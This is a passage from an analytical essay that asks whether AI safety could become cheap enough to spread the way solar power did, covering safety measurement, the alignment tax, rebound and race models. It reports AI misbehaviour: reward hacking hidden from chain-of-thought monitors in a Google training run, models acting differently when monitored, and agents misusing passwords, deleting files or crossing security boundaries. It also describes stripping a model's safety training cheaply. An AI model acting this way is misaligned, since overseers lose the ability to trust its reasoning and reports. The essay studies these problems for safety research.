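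One participant was more hopeful about funding. Developers know roughly what a training run of a given size costs, so a safer design might attract that money if its builders could make a strong enough case that it was safe. To make that case, they would need a way to measure safety.

### What the instruments measure

In 1958 the chemist Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The record, known as the Keeling curve, shows that the concentration has risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420. Physics explains how this increase causes warming, different instruments give the same reading, and the gas does not behave differently when someone is measuring it.

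The AI measurements that most resemble the Keeling curve track capability. They include METR's task lengths and the computing power that developers use for training, which the research group Epoch AI found was growing four- to fivefold a year. These figures show how powerful models are becoming but not whether they are safe, much as a count of power stations doesn't measure pollution.

Evaluators have to infer safety itself from other evidence, most simply from how a model behaves in tests. They sometimes use a honeypot, a staged situation in which the model could break a rule and apparently get away with it. A model that behaves well may be well aligned, or it may have recognised the test. The 25 experts UK AISI interviewed for its report *Loss of Oversight* (2026) disagreed about whether evidence from honeypots is meaningful. The institute has since found that models sometimes behave differently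 when they are monitored, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Steinhardt's own example of how this can go wrong is Volkswagen, which sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected when the car was on a dynamometer and cut its emissions during the test. American researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model could learn to behave well only in tests without anyone intending it.

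### When the evidence disappears and the problem doesn't

Evaluators can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers use other models to check it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety, but an imperfect and possibly fragile one. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the reasoning only has to help an observer identify what matters about the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm, even if it isn't a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

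A Google training run shows how developers can spoil this evidence. Models in training sometimes reward hack, meaning they get a high score through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google mistakenly applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning during the run.

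Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If shortcuts increased by the same 26% as the signs of them, the number of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

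The penalty probably caused this, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning. The model need not have been trying to hide anything. Training favoured reasoning without certain words, and leaving them out was easier than giving up the shortcuts. This was a small run, separate from the training of any Google product, so the effect may differ in size in larger models. But Google considers the risk serious enough not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

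Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it could also examine the solutions. But Guan and colleagues value written reasoning partly because it may reveal harmful goals that have not yet affected a model's behaviour, when there is no bad solution to find. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail in this situation, when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

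Written reasoning may also become less useful without any such mistake, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could do this with problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could do it only with problems that would take about six. In the institute's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become a less reliable guide as models grow more intelligent, though it relies on two indicators that it calls imperfect.

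UK AISI still considers monitors useful, but the trend is worse than anything the solar industry faced, because electricity meters don't become less accurate as solar panels improve.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, could provide a measure that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Researchers originally aimed to explain those computations completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic says the company's team has shifted towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

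A complete explanation has proved difficult, but a measurement can be useful long before there is a full theory of what it measures, as doctors found with body temperature. Lindsey reports progress in translating a model's internal activity into readable text, and Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors. One reason for the new focus is that Anthropic's models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

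Researchers can test an instrument of this kind by deliberately training a model with a hidden fault and checking whether the instrument finds it. This is probably the closest AI safety comes to calibrating a thermometer. But planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

### Scoring AI safety as a technical fix

Sarewitz and Nelson's three conditions give different results for each kind of safety technology.

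| | Alignment training | Cheap evaluation and audits | A safer kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodies the link between problem and solution | Mostly, for misalignment; hardly at all for misuse | No: someone has to act on the findings | Yes, if nobody can easily turn it back into an agent |
| Clear criteria for success | Only for failures that people can see | Partly: researchers can plant faults and look for them | Unknown until someone builds one |
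| Standardised core to improve | Partly: fine-tuning is standard, but may have to be reworked for each new model | Only beginning | None yet |

The last row should improve fastest. OpenAI wants its suite of monitoring tests to become the standard, according to a LessWrong post about the tests. A shared suite would let researchers work together on refining the same tests. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

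The middle row is the most serious problem for the solar argument. AI safety could improve much as solar panels did where failures are visible, because users notice when a model refuses a reasonable request or deletes the wrong file, and they can choose a better one. But users can't see hidden misalignment, just as nineteenth-century customers couldn't tell which dairies had skipped heating the milk. Competition would then reward whatever made a model look safe, and in Google's training run the quickest way to look safer was to stop mentioning the shortcuts.

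## Will safe AI become cheaper than unsafe AI, and would that lower the risk?

Some AI safety measures already pay for themselves, and competing developers adopted them without a law requiring it. The measures that would prevent the worst outcomes probably still cost developers more than they bring in. Even cheap safety measures lower the total risk only if developers don't respond by building something more dangerous, which they might do, based on some models of technology races.

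### What safety costs a developer

The glossary entry *Alignment Tax*, by markovial and others, describes a best case of "no tax", in which an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. In the worst case, aligning a system destroys all its performance. *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* quotes Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, dividing the tax into three parts. The performance tax is whatever alignment makes the model worse at. The development tax is the cost of researchers, computing and people to rate the model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model safe enough to release.

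Leike suggested measuring the performance tax in computing power. If an aligned model needs T% more computing power to do as well as the unaligned one, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. For a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gave a tax of 40%. A reader noticed that it should be 30%, because the model still needs one attempt on the other nine-tenths (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3).

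His estimates of the other two taxes come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions and released in 2022. He guessed that aligning it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and that most of this cost didn't depend on the model's size. A fixed cost becomes a smaller share of the total as models get more expensive. The delay had also shrunk, from about nine months for GPT-3 to three months, because OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

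Leike didn't expect this to continue automatically. He wrote that at some point the same techniques will stop working on more capable models, and developers will need AI to help judge work that people can't. Delay also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, as METR found, a developer that skips a three-month delay can offer agents that handle tasks about a third longer.

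More recent figures on safeguards against misuse are encouraging. In 2025 Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In January 2026 the company described a redesign in which a check that needs little computing screens every exchange, and a more demanding filter examines only the suspicious ones. The refusal rate fell to 0.05%, and the extra computing fell to about 1%. Solar module prices took about three decades to fall by a similar factor.

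But 1% is still a cost, and ordinary customers don't benefit from it, so these filters are more like scrubbers than solar panels. Safety measures would have to improve the product to spread as solar panels did.

### Can the tax be negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that safe AI has already become cheaper than unsafe AI, and its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

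Anthropic found in the same year that such training made large models more capable but made those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) less capable, so this alignment tax disappeared as models grew. Researchers had developed RLHF partly for safety, but the major developers all adopted it because they needed it for their products. Its adoption is the best evidence that an alignment method can spread for commercial reasons.

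People at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, explicitly compare alignment with solar power in their February 2025 essay *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*. It notes that the price of solar power fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and lists ten methods that are supposed to show safety and performance improving together.

The list is weaker evidence than it appears. Several of the methods made models better at mathematics or planning, which is little evidence of whether a model will pursue its user's aims. Another method averages a model's parameters from before and after RLHF to recover abilities that RLHF had damaged, so it is evidence that RLHF did impose an alignment tax.

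The essay attributes cheap solar power to research, policy support and scale, and doesn't claim that markets alone will be enough for safe AI. It calls for government grants, computing credits and preferential contracts, which it compares to feed-in tariffs. One reader asked whether officials could tell real alignment research from ordinary product development labeled as alignment. Germany's feed-in tariffs avoided this problem because they paid for electricity, which could be metered.

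Readers of the earlier essay raised a more basic objection. RLHF usually trains a model both to be helpful and to avoid causing harm. One reader thought that a developer who rewarded only helpfulness would get a more capable model, so training for harmlessness still reduces capability. The essay's reply was that GPT-4 differs from the version without RLHF in far more than its refusals. That is true of the two kinds of training combined, but a developer can train for helpfulness alone.

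Suppose that human feedback adds 10 points to a product's value, and that further work to remove hidden misalignment costs 4. A developer who does both is 6 points ahead of one who does neither, so alignment as a whole has a negative tax. But a rival who uses human feedback and skips the further work is 10 points ahead. Competition would therefore spread the use of human feedback and discourage the work on hidden misalignment. Another reader similarly argued that alignment research can make AI more useful on average while a dangerous system remains easier to build than a safe one.

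Whether a safety measure is profitable also depends on the period over which a company counts its profits. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an alignment measure as a tax if it hurts a company's bottom line over the next 3–12 months. By that definition, work that prevents a ruinous lawsuit in three years is a tax, and a company struggling to raise money may well treat it as one. The essay proposes looking for "windfalls", safety measures that pay off within the year, and telling companies about them.

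### Six reasons why AI could be worse placed than the climate

The case that the tax stays positive comes out most clearly in a debate beneath Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in the essay that people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals could hold their own against an AI that made long-term plans. A commenter called leogao was less hopeful. Even with decades of hard numbers, leogao wrote, major polluters still reject the evidence on climate change, and all this would be worse if renewable energy weren't competitive. The comment then gave six reasons to expect more trouble with AI:

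1. The most alarming failures will probably come shortly before AI becomes extremely powerful, which leaves a few years to respond, or none.
2. There are more remedies that don't work, and they are harder to tell from ones that do.
3. Developers can easily train away the visible signs of a problem without solving it.
4. About 80% of the technology for solving climate change exists or is within reach, and society can see what it would cost. Nobody knows what a solution to alignment will look like.
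5. Advanced AI is worth far more than fossil fuels, so more powerful interests will defend it.
6. Systems that really are aligned will always cost more than unaligned ones, in money, difficulty and time to market.

The sixth reason is that the tax cannot fall to zero. This follows largely from the third reason, because a model that only appears aligned is cheaper to produce than one that is aligned.

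In *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Edelman replied that climate change is hard because emissions are an externality, but that a misaligned AI is more like a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting. Both put the employer at serious risk, so companies spend money to prevent them even if they don't care about the rest of the world. If this is right, misalignment is mostly not an externality, and companies have a stronger incentive to pay for AI safety than they had to pay for clean energy.

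Leogao replied with a story in which AI systems begin to do things that resemble accounting fraud. Someone discovers that punishing a system for this makes it stop, and regulators require everyone to use the method. Visible failures become rarer, and people attribute the rest to a technique that still needs work. A few researchers object that the systems have only learned to avoid getting caught. Meanwhile AI takes over more of the economy, until a failure is catastrophic. Each business has acted sensibly from its own point of view, as does each patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic.

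Edelman found the story plausible but speculative, and objected that it requires people to ignore a concern researchers are already raising. He expected companies to act once misalignment hurt their profits, and expected plenty of smaller failures to learn from before a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the discussion, thought the situation would be much better if models deceived people only inconsistently, which he considered more likely, since occasional lapses would expose the deception.

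### Which failures does the customer notice and pay for?

The two sides are concerned about different failures. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the AI, from social alignment, with the interests of society. A salesman who lies to customers may be perfectly aligned with his employer. Edelman's comparison covers only direct alignment, and only cases where the employer finds out about the failure.

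| Failure | Does the customer notice? | Who pays? | What competition rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the wrong files | At once | The customer | Fixing it |
| An agent reports work as finished when it isn't | Later, if someone checks | Mostly the customer | Fixing it slowly, or hiding it better |
| An agent breaks into another company's system to complete a task | Perhaps not | The other company | Little, unless the law makes someone liable |
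| A model behaves well only until it has enough power not to | No | Everyone | Nothing |

Edelman seems right about the first row and leogao about the last. Their real disagreement is about the second row. A company trying to fix this failure can make the agent honest, or it can accidentally train the agent to write more convincing reports, and the customer may not be able to tell which it has done.

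Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current models often fall short on tasks that are very difficult or hard to check. To succeed, they sometimes use passwords they shouldn't, delete files or violate security boundaries. The paper predicts fewer such problems in ordinary programming, where a person works closely with the model. This is one heavy user's experience, but it is consistent with the idea that competition has removed more of the failures customers see than of those they don't.

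Even when everyone notices a catastrophe, most of the loss falls on people other than the developer. If a developer worth $500 billion causes $10 trillion of damage, a court can take everything it owns and still recover only 5% of the loss. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend far too little on preventing such an event. Insurance requirements or strict liability could raise that spending, but both depend on political support. The alignment tax, the extra cost of making AI safe, looks negative for everyday reliability but positive for preventing the failures that worry safety advocates most.

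### Rebound

Making a technology cleaner or safer often leads people to use more of it. Economists call this rebound, and in energy they measure it as the share of the expected saving that extra use takes back:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

If insulation should save a household 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, but the family responds to lower heating bills by warming two more rooms and saves only 800, the rebound is 20%. A 2007 review by the UK Energy Research Centre found that this direct effect was usually below 30% for heating and driving in rich countries. Rebound can also exceed 100%, which means total energy use rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal because they made steam power worth using in many more places.

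The same arithmetic applies to AI if total risk is roughly the amount of capability in use multiplied by the risk per unit of capability:

total risk = capability × risk per unit

If researchers halve the risk per unit of capability and developers change nothing else, total risk halves. If developers respond by raising capability by 40%, total risk still falls by 30%. If they double capability, total risk returns to its original level, and if they triple it, total risk rises to 50% above that level. Total risk falls only if capability grows by a smaller factor than the one by which the risk per unit falls.

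Multiplying the two may underestimate the risk. Danger might grow faster than capability, because more capable systems can do more harm when they fail and are harder to stop. If danger grows with the square of capability, a 41% increase in capability cancels a halving of the risk. However, developers who doubled capability at the same total risk would also have greatly increased AI's benefits. That is a real gain if the risk is of ordinary accidents, but poor consolation if the risk is extinction.

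This rebound problem is largely absent with solar power. A Pakistani farmer who runs a new irrigation pump on solar power uses more electricity than before, but the extra electricity emits almost no carbon. Rebound matters much more for an efficient petrol car, which still burns fuel on every extra mile. Safer AI will resemble the efficient car as long as each use carries some risk. AI would have to be almost entirely safe for extra use to matter as little as it does with a solar panel.

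### Moral hazard and artificial cooling

Climate researchers have debated whether solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, would provoke a similar response. The particles would reflect some sunlight within months and at low cost, but they would not remove carbon dioxide, so someone would have to keep spraying for as long as the gas remained. Many researchers worry that the prospect of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They call this moral hazard, after the tendency of insured people to take less care.

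*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, distinguishes risk compensation from moral hazard, which people often confuse. In risk compensation, people do more of something because it has become less likely to cause harm, as when a driver speeds because the car has better brakes. In moral hazard, people do more of it because someone else will bear the harm, as when a driver speeds because the insurer will pay for the car. Geoengineering could produce both, since people alive now would emit more and their descendants would have to keep spraying aerosols.

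Experiments with members of the public give little support to the worry. In a study published in 2016, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz told some of their German participants about geoengineering, then gave everyone a chance to spend money on reducing emissions. Those told about geoengineering spent more, perhaps because hearing about it convinced them that climate change was serious.

But the public doesn't decide how much coal a country burns. An oil company or a finance minister has much more to gain than an ordinary person from a reason to delay cutting emissions, and a laboratory experiment can't easily test how they would respond. A handful of companies and governments likewise make the important decisions about AI. Legislators who hear that safety technology is improving quickly may see less need for rules, and the solar argument leads to the same conclusion. If the technology then turns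 out to work only on visible failures, the public will bear the harm.

### A race in which cheaper safety helps

Game theorists have studied how competitors trade safety for speed, and their conclusions depend heavily on what the competitors can choose in the model. In the best-known model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

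A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is one. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, the teams don't care who wins. At e = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all the teams have chosen the same safety level. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by about x/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds x to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

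s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
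| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In this model, more rivals and more hostility both make disaster more likely. So does more information, which is the model's most surprising result and perhaps its least secure. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but drastically reduce safety to win when they discover they are close. They conclude that openness between rivals is usually less risky than secrecy. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win.

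The 2013 model has no variable for the cost of safety, but we can add one. Suppose a team loses λ points for each unit of safety, so that its score is c − λs. Dividing every score by λ gives c/λ − s and doesn't change who wins. Cheaper safety therefore has the same effect as a larger μ, which lowers the risk in all three columns of the table. With two bitter rivals who know nothing and μ = 1, halving the cost of safety reduces the probability of disaster from 50% to zero.

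This result is about as favourable to the solar argument as it could be. But the model rules out rebound, where teams respond to cheaper safety by building more dangerous AI, because it treats each team's capability as fixed.

### A race in which cheaper safety backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states racing to use a new technology that both learn more about over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning, but it also carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A state that waits long enough can master the technology and win without risking a disaster, unless its rival wins first.

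In one example, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If the powerful version's chance of causing one is above about 20%, the states can settle into a cautious pattern in which neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use only the weaker version if the other catches up. Given the example's other numbers, the race then has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster.

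Now suppose researchers make the powerful version safer, reducing its risk from 21% to 16%. Once that risk falls below about 17%, each state gains by deploying the most powerful version it has, whatever the other does, so caution is no longer stable. The chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17%. More safety research would lower that chance again, but even if the powerful version became nearly as safe as the weaker one, the chance of disaster would be about 5%, slightly higher than when both states were afraid to use the powerful version.

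This example shows that safety research can backfire, not that it usually does. It assumes that the states find the most cautious pattern available, which real rivals may not do, and that research improves only the powerful version. When rivals are already deploying the riskiest technology they have, each improvement in safety lowers the risk, because they can't become any more reckless. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when enmity is high, and it may help most in the race that looks most hopeless.

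Some newer work also finds that danger can restrain competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but will not race if it is high. A technology that lowered the risk enough could therefore start a race that fear had prevented.

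Risk may deter people less than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%. A game with modest stakes is weak evidence of how a company would respond to the risk of a real catastrophe. But if fear does little to slow developers down, making safety cheaper would not make them much less cautious.

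### When the gain survives

Whether cheaper safety lowers the risk from AI depends mostly on what is holding developers back now. If they would build more capable systems today but lack the chips, electricity or money, making those systems safer won't speed up development much, and most of the reduction in risk will remain. This seems to describe frontier developers most of the time. Their use of computing has been growing several-fold a year, and fear of accidents seems unlikely to be the main limit on that growth.

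Fear of accidents matters more when a developer decides whether to release a finished model. Several frontier developers have published frameworks that tie release to keeping certain risks below an acceptable level. Such a ceiling protects the public if developers respect it, but it allows a full rebound. If a new safeguard halves the risk, a developer can release a model that would be twice as dangerous without the safeguard and still meet the standard.

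Cheaper safety lowers risk only if someone tightens the limit on allowed risk as the technology improves, as governments did with their limits on CFCs. A frontier developer could tighten its own standard in the same way, but in a close race that would give its rivals an advantage.

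## Does it help if only some developers adopt the fix?

A household that installs solar panels cuts emissions whatever its neighbours do. If safety technology works the same way, the solar argument holds even if a few developers ignore it, because everyone else's adoption still reduces the risk. Whether AI works this way depends partly on how dangerous a single unsafe system is and partly on the kind of danger. Whether one developer has an accident depends little on other developers' precautions, but a terrorist can look for the developer who takes the fewest precautions.

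### How separate efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a shared benefit is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends on the least careful participant. If each family on a low-lying island looks after a stretch of the sea wall, whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch. In a best-shot problem, only the largest effort counts, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough for everybody.

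The economist Scott Barrett sorted international problems into the same three groups in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and Anomaly's 2009 review of the book gives his examples. One country with the right missile could deflect an asteroid for the whole world, which Barrett calls a single best effort. Eradicating polio takes every country, because the virus can spread again from wherever it survives. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, so other countries can do it without help from Monaco or Montenegro, which emit very little.

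A family that neglects its stretch of wall floods its own house, so it has little to gain by leaving the work to others. Hirshleifer found that free riding does much less damage in weakest-link problems like this than when efforts simply add up. It does more damage under the best-shot rule, where everyone can wait for someone else to succeed. The weakest-link result is encouraging for AI only if every developer takes the risk seriously. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible, or would rather run it than lose to a rival, will do too little about safety, and the most complacent developer determines how safe everyone is.

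Weakest-link problems also give stronger parties a reason to help weaker ones. Rich countries pay for polio vaccination in poor ones partly to protect themselves, and a leading AI developer might give its safety methods to rivals for the same reason. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety measures also advance capabilities, which is an obstacle to sharing them. For example, a developer that shared its methods for training on human feedback would also have strengthened its competitors.

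### Ten developers, one of them unsafe

If nine of ten equal emitters switch to clean energy, emissions fall by 90%. To see how AI compares, suppose that each of ten developers has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

If each of ten developers has a 5% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If nine of them adopt a fix that cuts their own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to about 6%, a reduction of roughly 85%, which is nearly as large as the one for carbon. But if each developer starts with a 50% risk, the same nine adoptions reduce the total only from 99.9% to about 50%.

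| Developers or emitters who adopt the fix | Emissions remaining | Total risk if an unsafe developer has a 5% chance | Total risk if an unsafe developer has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% | 99.9% |
| Five | 50% | 23% | 97% |
| Nine | 10% | 6% | 50% |
| All ten | 0% | 1% | 1% |

In the last column, the first five adoptions barely reduce the risk, and the tenth reduces it about as much as the other nine together. The analogy with solar power therefore fails only when a single unsafe system is very dangerous. Even then, nine adoptions are well worth having because they raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in two, though they don't solve the problem.

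The time period also matters. If a single developer that never adopts the fix has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it has a 64% chance of causing at least one within twenty years. A risk that looks tolerable over one year can become a weakest-link problem if nobody deals with the holdout.

Real developers also differ in how much danger they pose. Suppose the leader has the most capable system and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the other nine have a 1% chance each. The total risk is then 36%. It falls to 9% if only the leader adopts the fix, but only to 31% if everyone except the leader does. When most of the danger comes from the most advanced system, persuading its developer can reduce the total risk more than persuading the other nine. However, a developer may have taken the lead by skipping safety work, as the models of technology races predict.

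These sums assume that failures are independent. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that they may not be, because many products rely on the same few models, and an attack that works on one model may work on others with a similar design. If the same rare event would cause a failure at all ten developers, the total risk is 5% from the start, and nine adoptions barely reduce it because the tenth developer still fails. A popular fix could also have a hidden flaw that affects everyone who adopted it. Both possibilities make partial adoption less valuable than the table suggests.

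### Attackers can choose the least guarded model

The table suits accidents and loss of control better than misuse. If nine developers refuse to help with a biological weapon, someone who wants to build one will go to the tenth. The total risk may then hardly fall, even if any particular customer is unlikely to be dangerous. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy institute, makes the same point about countries. It warns that people could misuse a model to cause a catastrophe anywhere, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

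Climate policy has a milder version of this problem. When one country taxes carbon, some of its factories may move to a country that doesn't. But moving a steelworks takes years and a lot of money, whereas switching to a different AI model takes minutes.

If nine of ten developers adopt safeguards, those safeguards still help if the tenth has a weaker model. If that model is a year behind, the safeguards delay the danger by about a year, and defenders can use the better models in the meantime. The Carnegie Endowment notes that frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. A software company that uses such a model first can repair the flaws before attackers find them. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, proposes faster protection as one remedy, to shorten the period in which people can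 deploy dangerous systems but affordable defences don't yet exist.

Good enough defences would also lower the risk in the ten-developer example. In the worst case above, nine developers have adopted the fix and the tenth has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If defences stop four out of five of the catastrophes the tenth would otherwise cause, the total risk falls from 50% to about 11%. With perfect defences, one careful developer could protect everyone, and AI risk would become a single-best-effort problem like asteroid defence.

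AI can probably get closer to this for some threats than for others. A company can send a software repair to millions of computers in a day, but a hospital that doesn't install it remains exposed. A vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and distribute. It is much less clear what would stop a highly capable AI system that had escaped human control, and nobody has been able to test a defence against one.

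### A few developers, or thousands of users?

The few organisations that can train a frontier model are mostly in the United States or China. Cooperation is easier among so few than among billions of emitters, because each participant gets a larger share of the benefit. If every dollar spent on safety prevents three dollars of harm and a hundred countries share the benefit equally, a country gets back three cents for each dollar it spends and would rather let others pay. If only two countries share it, each gets back $1.50 per dollar and gains by spending even if the other does nothing.

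Economists call countries in that position a privileged group. Blomquist and colleagues think large states might act as one for AI safety, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. But they add that great powers acting separately could provoke each other into racing, which would undo some of the benefit.

Small groups have sometimes helped larger ones cooperate on climate change. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, mention a common view that the joint American and Chinese announcement on emissions before the Paris conference was meant to encourage less motivated countries. An AI agreement could also start with a small group.

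Nuclear weapons, which Newman thought might be a better model for AI, also began with very few actors, but that was not enough for agreement until their interests coincided. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons, including one by Boudreaux and colleagues. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from everyone else.

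Open-weight models bring in many more actors, because their developers publish the parameters and anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, and many capable open-weight models have followed. Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. Users can therefore make a safe model unsafe after its release, a problem that solar panels don't have, and the developer can't recall the copies.

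Small risks can add up to a serious one when many groups each pose one. In the ten-developer example, a developer that had adopted the fix posed a 0.1% risk. If a thousand separate groups each had the same chance of causing a catastrophe with a modified model, the total risk would be 63%. The real figure for each group may be far lower, since open-weight models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. But open-weight models keep improving, so an agreement among today's frontier developers would cover a given level of capability only until others could match it.

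### Does fear of a threshold make people cooperate?

Losing control of AI could involve crossing a threshold, like passing a tipping point in the climate. If everyone knew where the threshold was, fear might be enough to make them stop before reaching it. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this idea with 500 students in Germany.

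The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The average threshold was always 150 chips, but some groups knew the exact number and others knew only a range. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

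A group that needed 150 chips did best if each player bought ten cheap ones and five expensive ones. Each player then received €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
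| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Widening the range slightly, to 140 to 160, destroyed cooperation, as the theory predicted, and every group was certain to fail.

The reason is how much difference one more chip makes. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range W chips wide, an extra chip within that range raises the chance of success by 1/W, which is worth 15/W euros to the player who buys it. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, so it is worth buying only if:

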